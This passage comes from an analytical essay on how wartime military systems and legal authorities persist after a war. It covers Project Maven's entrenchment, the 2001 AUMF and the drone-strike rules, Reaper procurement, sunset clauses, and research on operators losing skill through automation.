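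In 2023 Project Maven moved to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes imagery. It became a program of record there, according to a Palantir press release cited by DefenseScoop (2026). Palantir develops the Maven Smart System, the platform that commanders use. The system combines drone video, satellite images, intelligence reports and maps, and helps users identify targets and choose a response. The system itself became a program of record later.

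Maven's contracts grew quickly. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that a five-year deal in 2024 extended the platform to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations. Defense Daily's *Amid Soaring Demand, Palantir Gets $795 Million Boost For Maven Smart System* (2025) reported an addition to that $480 million deal, which brought the total to nearly $1.3 billion through May 2029. By January 2026, before the war with Iran, Maven had about 50,000 users.

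By September the Maven Smart System had more than 100,000 users. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, the Pentagon official who gave both numbers, connected the increase with the war. At the same event, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Both officials were promoting the system, and a count of strikes doesn't show how many were correct or how many would have happened without the software. The number of users is better evidence of how much the armed forces now depend on it.

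On 9 March, the tenth day of the war, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Smart System's transition to a program of record by the end of September. He wrote that the new status would provide "stable funding and resourcing", according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). That status gives Maven a protected line in the department's multi-year spending plan, according to Tom's Hardware. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the memo contained almost two dozen instructions, including moving administration from the NGA to a new program office under the Pentagon's AI chief and putting all the contracts under an existing Army agreement. Eight days before the deadline, Harper described the transition as ordered by Feinberg but did not say that it was complete.

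The 2027 budget request includes more than $2 billion for command-and-control licenses and engineering support. More than $1.5 billion of this would expand access to Maven, according to a DefenseScoop report summarized in PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. The budget documents attribute the increase to the move from a rapidly deployed product to a program of record, according to PureSource News. ISS Tracker's *Pentagon seeks $2.3 billion for Maven AI battlefield system* gives a different figure of $2.3 billion over five years for Maven and a related network that links intelligence to weapons. Either most of the money comes in the first year or the two reports count different budget lines. Both figures are requests, and Congress may change them.

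Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military once used to analyze data, according to Stanley (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Its uses now include logistics, force readiness and budget data (ExecutiveGov, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). The Marine Corps has replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. A license that took effect on 1 October lets every Marine command, including the reserves, use the platform, and the Corps is encouraging each command to name someone to lead the platform's introduction (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

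A government that wanted to drop Maven would therefore have to restore the old systems or buy new ones, retrain tens of thousands of people and find another way for Marines to file their reports. Economists call this *lock-in*, when reversing a choice costs more than continuing it, even if the original reason for it is gone. Maven may already be locked in, whether or not the paperwork on its new status is finished.

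A permanent budget line for software also does not settle what the software will do. A Pentagon project called Agent Network is meant to add AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks on their own, to command systems such as Maven, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Of the four layers, the organization and its money could become permanent first, and the operating mode could change later without a new program for Congress to debate.

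Maven only partly supports the ratchet view. The war roughly doubled its users and probably hastened the order to make it permanent. But Maven had grown from thousands of users to 50,000 before the first strike on Iran, under contracts that already ran to 2029. Cowen's objection about Sweden applies here too, because much of the growth would probably have happened without the war.

### An office that did not last

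The Army founded the Rapid Equipping Force in 2002. In October 2015, after most US combat troops had left Iraq and Afghanistan, *Army retains wartime rapid acquisition teams* (Serbu, 2015) reported that the office and its sister unit, the Asymmetric Warfare Group, were now a permanent part of the Army. Five years later the Army announced that it would close both by 30 September 2021.

The Army closed the office while American troops were still in Afghanistan, because it had lost interest in that kind of war. Defense News (2020) reported that the Army was turning from insurgents to Russia and China, which had put the office's usefulness in question. In *Army to discontinue Asymmetric Warfare Group and Rapid Equipping Force* (2020), the Army said that the people and money would do more good in its fighting units. Defense One's *US Army To Dissolve Rapid Equipping Force, Asymmetric Warfare Group*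 (2020) noted that some observers were concerned.

The Army moved the Rapid Equipping Force's programs and equipment to other agencies and sent the office's lessons to an archive. Suits describes how the office had organized the Army's first experiment in countering drones and then bought the DroneDefender, a rifle-shaped device for disrupting them. By 2020, a joint office was already coordinating counter-drone work. The equipment could therefore outlast the organization that specialized in buying it quickly. The need for speed came back within a few years. When Hegseth signed his memorandum on counter-drone weapons in September 2026, he was trying to remove the kind of delay that the Rapid Equipping Force had existed to avoid.

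The two cases may have turned out differently because closing Maven would immediately affect more people. Soldiers went to the Rapid Equipping Force with unusual problems, and once it had delivered a device, they could use it without the office. Maven's users depend on it every day for routine work. Maven also has a single large contractor and the backing of the deputy secretary, and the Pentagon expects to need it against China as much as against Iran. Two cases can't show which of these factors matters most.

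A budget line doesn't fully protect a program. In its 2027 request, the Pentagon proposed reducing or ending funding for the E-7A radar aircraft and for the Black Hawk and Chinook helicopters, according to the Congressional Research Service. The two helicopters have served for decades and have many crews, manufacturers and supporters in Congress. A wartime system that becomes permanent must compete with other programs for funding each year, and it can lose that funding.

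### When the machine has taken the post

Budgets also affect automation through staffing. Once a machine can do a job, a service that is short of people tends to reassign those who did it. Ukraine's shortage of troops now gives it a reason to do this with drones. After the war, the original jobs may no longer be in the service's official staffing plans, and restoring them takes more people than there are jobs to fill.

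A hypothetical army has 200 lookout posts, each of which needs one soldier on watch day and night, or 168 hours a week. A soldier on a 40-hour week stands watch for perhaps 34 hours after leave, illness and training, so each post needs about five soldiers (168 ÷ 34) and the 200 posts need about 1,000. In wartime the army installs cameras and detection software at every post and sends the 1,000 lookouts to the front.

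When the war ends, a minister who wants human lookouts again has to find 1,000 soldiers just as the army is sending people home. Suppose none of the old lookouts return, the army trains 200 new ones a year, and a tenth of those already serving leave each year. The army would then reach 1,000 only in the seventh year, and it would need the cameras until then, even if nobody believed they were better than people. The minister could instead make a partial rollback, restoring 40 posts with 200 soldiers in one year and leaving the rest to the cameras.

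The illustration assumes that the machine saves labor. Daniel Vardiman, a US Navy fellow who wrote about military automation for the Atlantic Council, doubts that it usually does. A five-inch gun on an American destroyer in the Second World War needed between 15 and 27 sailors, and today's version needs six. But a wartime Fletcher-class destroyer had a crew of 329, and a modern Arleigh Burke-class destroyer still has between 300 and 400. The Navy used the sailors it saved for additional tasks, including missile defense and firing cruise missiles.

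Drones show a similar pattern. Vardiman describes the system behind the Predator, an early US drone, as labor-intensive. People on the ground still have to fly it, maintain it and study what it records. Its successor, the MQ-9 Reaper, costs $737 an hour to operate by the Pentagon's reimbursement rates, against $22,397 for the crewed U-2 spy plane. However, the U-2 flies much higher and does a different job, so the Predator mostly added to what the military could do rather than replacing the older plane. Demand for the Predator then soared. A lower hourly cost doesn't save money if commanders ask for many more hours, and each extra hour produces more video for somebody to watch. Maven's first task was to relieve the analysts of some of that work.

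Vardiman goes too far in predicting that automation will never save manpower, since he relies on two examples and acknowledges that more research is needed. Even if he is right, automation that saves no labor overall can be hard to reverse. A drone force with thousands of operators, mechanics and analysts has more people with a career interest in keeping it than a small force does. On the destroyer, a captain who wanted to work the gun by hand again would need 9 to 21 more sailors, and would have to take them from the missiles or another job the ship now has to do.

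## Legal authority without an end date: the US armed drone program

A pilot and a sensor operator on the ground fly the Predator and the Reaper by satellite link, watch the aircraft's video and release its weapons. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9 Reaper* (2026), a US Air Force fact sheet, calls the Reaper a remotely piloted aircraft. Very little of the decision about whom to attack is automated. The program shows how permission to strike can outlast a war, along with the crews, bases and aircraft that make strikes possible, but it is therefore much weaker evidence about machines that choose their own targets.

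The United States first fired missiles from Predators in combat in Afghanistan in October 2001. A year later the CIA used one to kill six people in a car in Yemen, far from any battlefield. American troops left Iraq in 2011, went back in 2014 to fight the Islamic State group, and left Afghanistan in August 2021. Yet in 2025, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026), the US military used force in Iraq, Syria, Yemen, Somalia and Nigeria, and against Iran and alleged drug traffickers at sea. The White House doesn't say which of these attacks were drone strikes.

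### One sentence from 2001

Congress passed the Authorization for Use of Military Force on 14 September 2001, and it became law four days later. Its central sentence lets the president use force against those he determines carried out or aided the attacks of 11 September, or sheltered the people who did, to prevent further attacks by them. The sentence names neither al-Qaeda nor Afghanistan. The law has no expiry date, as the National Constitution Center notes, and remains in force.

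Lawyers for successive presidents gradually extended the 2001 law through each group's links to al-Qaeda. Al-Qaeda had carried out the September 11 attacks and the Taliban had sheltered it, so the law plainly covered both. The lawyers then counted groups that joined al-Qaeda's fight as "associated forces". In 2014 the Obama administration argued that the law still applied to the Islamic State group because it had begun as al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, although al-Qaeda had by then disowned it. Carlissa Carson, a law professor and former Army intelligence officer, told The Washington Times (2025) that the lack of an end date or geographical limits, along with phrases such as "associated forces", had allowed presidents to stretch the law to enemies that did not exist in 2001.

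Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine critical of US military interventions, points out that the phrase "associated forces" appears nowhere in the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force. But Congress helped presidents stretch the law by using the phrase in a 2011 law on military detention and continuing to fund the operations.

*It's Time to Repeal the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force* (Dixon, 2026) argues that administrations have used the law beyond any reasonable reading to fight worldwide without a foreseeable end. Repeal might change less than Dixon hopes, because presidents have other legal grounds for counterterrorism operations. The Costs of War Project, a research group that studies the wars since 2001, found such operations in dozens of countries where the government had not relied on the 2001 law, though the count was not limited to air strikes (Common Dreams,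 2021).

The White House's account of 2025 is inconsistent about the legal basis for using force in Iraq, Syria and Nigeria. Its opening attributes the use of force there to the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution, and cites the 2001 law only for detention at Guantánamo Bay. A page later, it puts operations in the same three countries under the 2001 law. This may be careless drafting, or officials may consider either basis sufficient. If they do, the law's main use is to spare a president from having to rely on the Constitution alone.

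### Bases that other governments can close

A crew can fly a drone from Nevada, but the aircraft has to take off within range of its targets, usually from a foreign country. Pakistan made the United States leave the Shamsi airfield in 2011, after American aircraft killed 24 Pakistani soldiers near the Afghan border. In Niger, the United States spent about $110 million on a drone base at Agadez and handed it over in August 2024 because the new military government wanted the Americans out. The United States also lost its bases in Afghanistan when it withdrew. Drones monitoring the country then had to fly from around the Persian Gulf and spent much of each flight getting there and back.

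Foreign governments have forced rollbacks that Congress did not. These had limited effect on the program because the United States could move its aircraft to another host country. Strikes in Pakistan continued for years after the United States lost the use of Shamsi air base.

The crews are harder to cut. The Air Force promises commanders 56 "combat lines", each of which keeps a Reaper over an area around the clock. The lookout posts in the earlier illustration needed about five people for each place on watch. If Reaper crews work similar hours, 56 lines need about 560 pilots and sensor operators (56 × 2 × 5), not counting mechanics, analysts or instructors. Many crew members belong to the Air National Guard, the part-time force that the states share with the federal government. Twelve Guard units in 11 states still flew the Reaper in mid-2026, officials told the Congressional Research Service,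 according to Military Times' *Heavy losses of MQ-9 Reaper to factor in future plans to divest* (2026). This means that 22 senators represented a state with a Guard Reaper unit.

### Rules that each president rewrites

The 2001 law allows the president to use force, but leaves him to decide who in the government may order a strike and how sure they must be. Presidents since Barack Obama have set this out in written rules for strikes outside "areas of active hostilities", the places they treat as war zones. They have used the rules to move engagement authority, the power to order a strike, up towards the White House or down towards commanders.

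Obama issued the first set of rules for strikes outside war zones in May 2013. Siemion (2017), in *Presidential Policy Guidance*, discusses them in the context of terrorist threats from abroad and rapid progress in armed drones. The rules required that a target pose a continuing and imminent threat to Americans and that officials have near certainty that the strike would not kill or injure civilians.

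Donald Trump replaced these rules in 2017 with his Principles, Standards, and Procedures, which dropped the requirement of an imminent threat. *Trump's Secret Rules for Drone Strikes and Presidents' Unchecked License to Kill*, from the civil liberties group ACLU, describes how the new rules gave agency heads the main responsibility for proposing and carrying out operations, and let the president quickly grant them more flexibility. The ACLU objects to presidents of both parties claiming an unchecked power to kill.

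Joe Biden restricted strikes outside war zones when he took office in January 2021 and issued permanent rules in October 2022. According to Kokotakis (2023), operators needed the president's permission to attack suspected militants outside conventional war zones and had to be nearly certain that the strike would not harm civilians. The rules exempted Iraq and Syria. Just Security's *The Biden Drone Playbook* described them as largely a return to Obama's standards.

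Trump rescinded Biden's rules on 30 January 2025 and restored his own from 2017. The public found out about a month later, when CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reported that Hegseth had signed a directive in Germany relaxing oversight and widening the range of people commanders could target. Hegseth confirmed the story by posting "Correct", according to Air Force Times (2025). Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that commanders no longer needed case-by-case approval from Washington. In its 2026 report, the White House still described the restored rules as the framework for such strikes.

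Supporters of the looser rules say that terrorists move before Washington can answer a request. Brian Hughes, a spokesman for Trump's National Security Council, said in the Washington Examiner's *Trump eases requirements on military raids and airstrikes* that "Biden-era bureaucracy" had kept the military from doing its job. Approval does take time, but the delay also gives somebody a chance to notice a mistake. On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, a drone strike controlled by people at every step killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The officers who ordered it feared another bombing and had misread the aid worker's movements.

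Between 2013 and 2025, presidents rewrote the strike rules four times, while Congress left the 2001 law unchanged. Biden's version rolled back delegated authority, but it lasted only while he was in office because another president could undo it by signing new rules.

### Counting the strikes

Nobody publishes a single reliable series of US drone strikes. The CIA does not normally confirm its own, and the military usually counts strikes by drones and crewed aircraft together. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, released a combined figure of 473 strikes outside war zones from 2009 to 2015, without a breakdown by country or year, and later reported another 53 for 2016. In 2019 Trump revoked the order that required these annual reports.

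Outside groups fill part of the gap. The think tank New America and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in London compiled lists of strikes in Pakistan, mainly from press reports. US Air Forces Central and US Africa Command have published their own figures for the wars that the military acknowledges.

| Country | Before August 2021 | Afterwards | What the figures cover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
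| Pakistan | 122 strikes in 2010 (New America) or 128 (the Bureau) | No known campaign; New America's last recorded strike was in 2018 | Drone strikes pieced together from press reports, often in places reporters could not visit |
| Afghanistan | 7,423 weapons released in 2019 (Air Forces Central) | A drone strike in Kabul in July 2022 killed al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri | The 2019 figure counts bombs and missiles, most of them probably from crewed aircraft |
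| Somalia | 63 strikes in 2019 (Africa Command) | About 15 in 2022, more than 100 in 2025 (New America for 2025) | Air strikes by any type of aircraft |

The rows can't be added together, because one counts weapons and the others count strikes. They show that strikes rose and fell a great deal under the same law. The campaign in Pakistan ended years before the withdrawal from Afghanistan, and Congress had no part in ending it. In Somalia, strikes fell under Biden's rules and rose to a record after Trump lifted them. The rules appear to have affected the number of strikes, but the militant group al-Shabaab also began a large offensive in early 2025, which would have brought more strikes under almost any president.

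### The Air Force tries to stop buying Reapers

The Air Force was trying to give up the Reaper drone even as presidents kept the legal authority to carry out strikes. The Reaper entered service in 2007 and became the Air Force's main drone for surveillance and strikes in the Middle East, where the enemy could seldom shoot it down. Against Russia or China, it would be slow and vulnerable. For fiscal year 2020, the Air Force asked for only 12, its smallest request in at least five years. It wanted to fund three from its regular budget, but Congress paid for all 12 from the war-expenses account, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

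A year later the Air Force, which had planned to buy 31 more Reapers over four years, asked for none. It requested $172 million for training equipment, satellite hardware and closing the production line, according to Inside Defense. The House Appropriations Committee wanted to buy 16 Reapers, while its Senate counterpart wanted none. Defense News (2020) reported that the final law added $286 million for all 16. For fiscal 2022 the Air Force again asked for none, and Defense Daily's *House Defense Appropriators Advise Restart of Air Force MQ-9 Buy* described a House proposal to add six.

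General Atomics, the manufacturer, said the extra money reflected the aircraft's "tremendous utility", and commanders' demand for Reapers supports that claim. The company also stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars under the Air Force's plan. Members of Congress had both reasons to save the production line, and the votes don't show which mattered more.

The Air Force had wanted to stop buying Reapers, and General Atomics closed the production line in 2025 after the service confirmed that it would buy no more. In 2021 the Air Force expected to fly the Reaper until 2035, according to Defense Daily. But the fleet was already shrinking. The War Zone reported from budget documents that it fell from 231 aircraft to 165 in the year to October 2025, 24 below the 189 that the Air Force had long treated as its minimum.

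After MQ-9 Reapers were lost in Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, Lieutenant General David Tabor told a Senate hearing in May that the Air Force wanted to buy back as many as it could (Military Times, *Air Force MQ-9 fleet drops to 135 aircraft after Iran combat losses*, 2026). General Atomics had fewer than ten new or company-owned aircraft for sale (Military Times, *Air Force dubs MQ-9 the ‘MVP’ of Epic Fury*, 2026). Restarting the production line would take two to three years.

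The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counted about 185 Reapers in the US military at the start of the war, including 20 in the Marine Corps but excluding those of the intelligence agencies. An April news report put the losses at 24. In August the Washington Post, citing three officials, put them at 45 or more, about a quarter of the fleet. The losses confirmed the Air Force's view that a capable enemy could shoot Reapers down. Commanders still wanted them, as Congress had expected, since the Air Force chief of staff called the Reaper perhaps the war's most valuable player. The 16 aircraft Congress added in 2020 would replace about a third of the losses reported in August.

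Congress has responded by trying to rebuild the fleet. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Senators Want to Build Back MQ-9 Fleet by 2028* reported that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a measure to limit retirements and increase the inventory by 2028. The measure would require at least 45 more Reapers, according to Defense Daily. Other proposals would forbid the Air Force from retiring the Reaper until a replacement works. None of this is settled. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that the House passed its version of the annual defense bill in July, a week after a Senate vote to open debate failed.

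The Air Force would rather buy a successor, which it calls the Massed Modular Aircraft. It wants a drone cheap enough to lose, at around $10 million without its full equipment, whereas a Reaper with every sensor costs up to $50 million. Plans range from at least 180 aircraft to 500, but the service has not yet requested money to buy any. In Military Times' *US Air Force speeds Reaper successor timeline after Iran losses* (2026), Lieutenant General Christopher Niemi, who is in charge of modernizing the Air Force, says that what makes the Reaper special "has nothing to do with the aircraft itself". His claim fits the service's record of keeping up its mission with fewer aircraft. Its Reaper fleet has more than halved since fiscal 2022, yet in May it was still flying all 56 combat lines.

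### The Iraq authorization after Saddam Hussein

It is hard to tell whether the 2001 law stayed in force because the threat did. Al-Zawahiri had helped to lead al-Qaeda in 2001, and he was living in the Afghan capital when a US drone strike killed him almost a year after the withdrawal. The Islamic State group seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014, and US forces attacked two of its sites in Nigeria in December 2025 with the Nigerian government's consent. A president could reasonably argue that such enemies had never gone away, and that they would simply have waited for an end date set in 2001 to pass.

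The same record also fits the view that officials kept finding new threats to which they could apply the authority. Each new group gave them a reason to keep the law, and the law let them fight that group without asking Congress whether it justified a war. There was no quiet period between enemies to show whether the authority would have lapsed.

The 2002 authorization for war with Iraq is a cleaner test, because it clearly outlasted the threat it was written for. Congress passed it that October to let the president defend the United States against "the continuing threat posed by Iraq", which then meant Saddam Hussein's government. US forces overthrew that government in 2003, and Obama declared the war over in 2011, but Congress left the law in place. In 2020, when Iraq's government was an American partner, the Trump administration cited the law to justify the drone strike in Baghdad that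 killed Qassem Soleimani, an Iranian general. Trump and Biden both used it for strikes on militias backed by Iran, according to FCNL (2025), a Quaker lobby that campaigned for repeal.

Repeal was slow even though few people defended the law. The House voted for it in June 2021 and the Senate in March 2023. Neither bill became law, because the votes fell in different Congresses and unfinished bills expire when a Congress ends, as JURIST's *US Senate votes to repeal Iraq military authorizations* (2025) explains. In 2025 both chambers put repeal into the same defense bill, and Trump signed it on 18 December. Roll Call (2025) reported that he had threatened to veto a repeal in his first term but made no public objection this time. The new law also ended the authorization for the 1991 Gulf War, which had been in force for nearly 35 years.

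Task & Purpose, a military news site, predicted that the repeal would change nothing in practice while the 2001 law stood. In its report, the White House says US forces continued to operate in Iraq and Syria under the 2001 law, which supports the prediction for those two countries. The repeal was a real rollback, but of an authorization that presidents no longer needed, so it is a poor guide to how Congress would treat one that they use.

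### What expiry dates have achieved

A war authorization without an expiry date, or *sunset clause*, works like the battery's veto setting, since it continues until somebody stops it. Ending it takes a new law, and if the president vetoes that law, two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override him. He can therefore keep the authority with the support of just over a third of one chamber. If the authorization has an expiry date, it lapses when Congress does nothing, and the president needs majorities in both chambers to renew it.

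Congress wrote the National Emergencies Act of 1976 after finding that emergencies declared in 1933 and 1950 were still in force. Under the act, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which requires only a short notice. Renewal has become routine. Presidents have extended the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year since, and more than forty emergencies were in force in 2025. According to *Authority Will Not Sleep* (Foresight by Meridian, 2026), George W. Bush's emergency of 14 September 2001, which allows the president to call up reservists, has been renewed by every president since, most recently in September 2025.

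Congress originally gave itself a way to end an emergency without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled against that type of procedure in 1983, so Congress now has to pass a law, which the president can veto. In 2019, Trump vetoed two attempts to end the emergency he had declared on the Mexican border. Congress did end the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, but Biden had already announced that he would let it expire in May.

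Surveillance law has done somewhat better, because some of the powers it grants expire unless Congress votes to renew them. The Patriot Act of 2001 set 16 expanded investigative and surveillance powers to expire in December 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 but kept end dates on the other two, one of which the government was secretly using to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. After Edward Snowden, a government contractor, exposed this in 2013, the next deadline gave Congress leverage. The two powers lapsed briefly in June 2015, and Congress restored them only in a law that stopped the bulk collection. They lapsed again in March 2020, and Congress did not renew them.

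Another surveillance power, created in 2008, lets the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, after increasingly difficult debates. Deadlines seem to have the most effect when the public has learned something new about how officials use the power. The public has fewer chances to learn this about strike programs, because much of the evidence is secret and the people harmed live abroad.

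The War Powers Resolution of 1973 already requires a president who sends forces into hostilities to stop after 60 days, with up to 30 more to withdraw them, unless Congress has authorized the fighting. The 2001 law counts as authorization, so the limit doesn't apply to operations under it. The limit did apply to the 2026 hostilities with Iran, which Congress had not authorized. As the deadline approached, the administration argued that the ceasefire of 7 April had stopped the 60-day count, and on 1 May Trump told Congress that hostilities had "terminated". Military action resumed on 7 July, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance latest attempt to limit Trump's Iran war powers*.

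Another 60 days passed. In September the Senate rejected a House resolution to withdraw US forces, by 49 votes to 50. CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support* reported that one Republican, Thom Tillis, changed sides because the deadline had gone by. Even a successful vote might not have ended the war, because administrations of both parties have long held that such a resolution cannot bind the president. Officials who can decide when a period of fighting began and ended can usually avoid a limit that depends on those dates.

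A fixed end date in the 2001 law would have been harder to get around. If the law had expired every five years, Congress would have had to vote on renewing it in 2006, 2011, 2016 and 2021. It would almost certainly have renewed the law in 2006, when the war in Afghanistan was going badly, and probably in 2016, when the Islamic State group still held Mosul. The votes in 2011, after US forces killed Osama bin Laden, and in September 2021, just after the withdrawal from Afghanistan, are harder to predict. Even a renewal would have given members a chance to specify which enemies and countries the law covered. If Congress had refused to renew it, a president could still have claimed power under Article II, as Trump did for Iran, Yemen and the attacks at sea, but the 60-day limit would then have applied, and the president would have needed a legal argument for continuing past it each time.

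Proposals to change the 2001 law are nearly as old as the strike rules. The Congressional Research Service (2015) had already described several years of them. Pramila Jayapal and colleagues from both parties introduced the *Sunset for the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force Act* (2025) two days before Trump signed the Iraq repeal. The bill would repeal the 2001 law. The House sent it to its foreign affairs committee. If the committee does nothing, the bill will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027, and the 2001 law will remain in force.

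## Loss of manual skills and dependence on the machine

Congress could repeal the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force with one law, and a president can cancel strike rules with a signature. But an order to do a job by hand again works only if somebody still knows how. The longer a machine has done the job, the fewer people remain who can do it, so a reversal that would be fairly easy in the first year of peace can later take many years.

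People lose proficiency in a manual skill when they stop practicing, but they can often regain it with practice. If the service has also closed the course, reassigned the instructors and thrown out the manuals, it must first find people who can teach. If it has removed the levers, dials or plotting boards, it must design, buy and install new ones before anyone can practice.

### Why operators are least ready when the machine fails

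In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can and leave people with the remaining tasks, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Operators need manual skill to take over from an automated system, and watching the system doesn't maintain that skill. An experienced operator adjusts a process with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner tends to overshoot the target and then overcorrect. This timing fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner. Operators also take over only when something has gone wrong, which makes the process harder to control than usual.

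Operators also need to understand how the process behaves, which they learn mostly by running it, and they need to know its current state. In manually controlled plants, some operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a computer gets no such preparation.

Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cites research in which even highly motivated people could not pay effective attention to a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happened on it. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the computer was given the task because it can decide faster and weigh more factors than a person can, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them.

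Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practice on simulators. A crude simulator can teach the basics, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast reactions, and no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene. But when a machine seldom fails, budget officials are likely to cut training, much as the Army did for its Patriot crews after 1991.

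Bainbridge argued from earlier research in her short paper and did not measure how quickly skills disappear. The first supervisors of an automated plant used to run it by hand, and she noted a concern that such plants were "riding on their skills". Their successors will never have had those skills, which is her most useful point for the years after a war. Hawley and colleagues repeated this warning for air defense in 2005. They added that crews must learn both manual and automatic operation, although automatic operation deprives them of manual practice. Crew members who seldom need to coordinate can also get worse at working together.

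### How fast a trained group disappears

Suppose an army has 100 operators who know the manual method when it closes the course that teaches it. Each year 15 percent of the remaining operators leave, and nobody new learns the method. After five years, 44 of the original 100 are left (100 × 0.85⁵), and after ten, 20 (100 × 0.85¹⁰).

The army then reopens the course at its old size of 15 people a year, which used to be just enough to replace those who left. The last column shows how slowly the group recovers if new graduates leave at the same rate.

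| Years since the change | Trained people left after the course closes | Trained people after it reopens ten years later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 20 |
| 2 | 72 | 42 |
| 5 | 44 | 64 |
| 10 | 20 | 84 |

Ten years after the course reopens, the army is still 16 people short. To get back to 100 in two years, it would have to train about 46 people a year, three times the old number, in a school that has lost its staff. This shortage is separate from the missing posts in the earlier lookout example, because a minister could restore every post in the official staffing plan and still have nobody qualified to fill most of them.

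The figures are probably too optimistic for the end of a war, when many people leave at once. If half the group went home in the first year and 15 percent left in each later year, only 26 would remain after five years. The calculation also treats everyone who stays as fully skilled, but some would be rusty and others would have moved to jobs far from the equipment.

### Forgetting and not paying attention

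Departures are easier to count than changes in the skills of those who stay. Someone may perform badly without the machine because they have lost the skill, or because they have got used to help and stopped concentrating. Regular practice is the main remedy for a lost skill. If the problem is attention, removing the machine's help might be enough.

Autopilots do much of the flying on airliners. In a study published in 2014, Stephen Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and his colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' ability to read instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even if they said they seldom practiced. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognizing failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered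 more while the automation was on also tended to do worse on these mental tasks. Lost skill and inattention may both have played a part, and they are hard to separate because the experiment did not follow the same pilots over years. The results suggest that Bainbridge's concern applies more to thinking than to handling the controls.

More data comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. It compared 795 examinations from the three months before the centers introduced AI with 648 from the three months or so afterwards. All were done without AI, but in the second period the doctors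 used it on other days. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

These doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, so they are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues assume that people who rely on such software become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. That would be a problem of attention, although the paper's title uses the word "deskilling".

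Other changes at the centers may also have contributed. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, no better than before they had it. An earlier trial of the same software had reported a relative improvement of about 20 percent, which would have raised the original rate to about 34 percent. Poland had suspended its screening program in January 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors or a different mix of patients could explain part of the fall, although it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

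A Norwegian trial came closer to testing for lasting loss of skill, because it took the AI software away. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before, during and after their use of AI. The table gives the percentage of examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

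| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

Neither group's results after AI was removed differed significantly from its results before AI was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so they may have lost a modest amount of skill, but probably not as much in relative terms as the fall in Poland. The results for the less experienced doctors are weaker evidence, because three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase and all had gained experience during the trial.

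Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary and disappear once the AI has gone, which would fit the explanation based on attention. Sánchez (2026), reviewing AI in diagnosis in *Augmentation or erosion?*, concluded that the evidence of harm from relying on AI doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are. Learning with a machine may even help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported better quality measures in later colonoscopies by doctors who had trained with AI, but they studied only six doctors.

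None of these studies covers close to ten years without practice, so they can't rule out the long decline that Bainbridge feared. The military evidence is weaker, because Hawley and colleagues took no new measurements and reviewed other people's research, much of it civilian. The Patriot crews who did badly in the Army's 2005 and 2006 tests seem never to have mastered the job, so their results suggest poor training rather than forgotten skill. The case that reversal gets harder with time therefore rests more on the departure of trained people and the loss of schools and equipment than on proof that individuals forget.

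### Sextants return to the Navy

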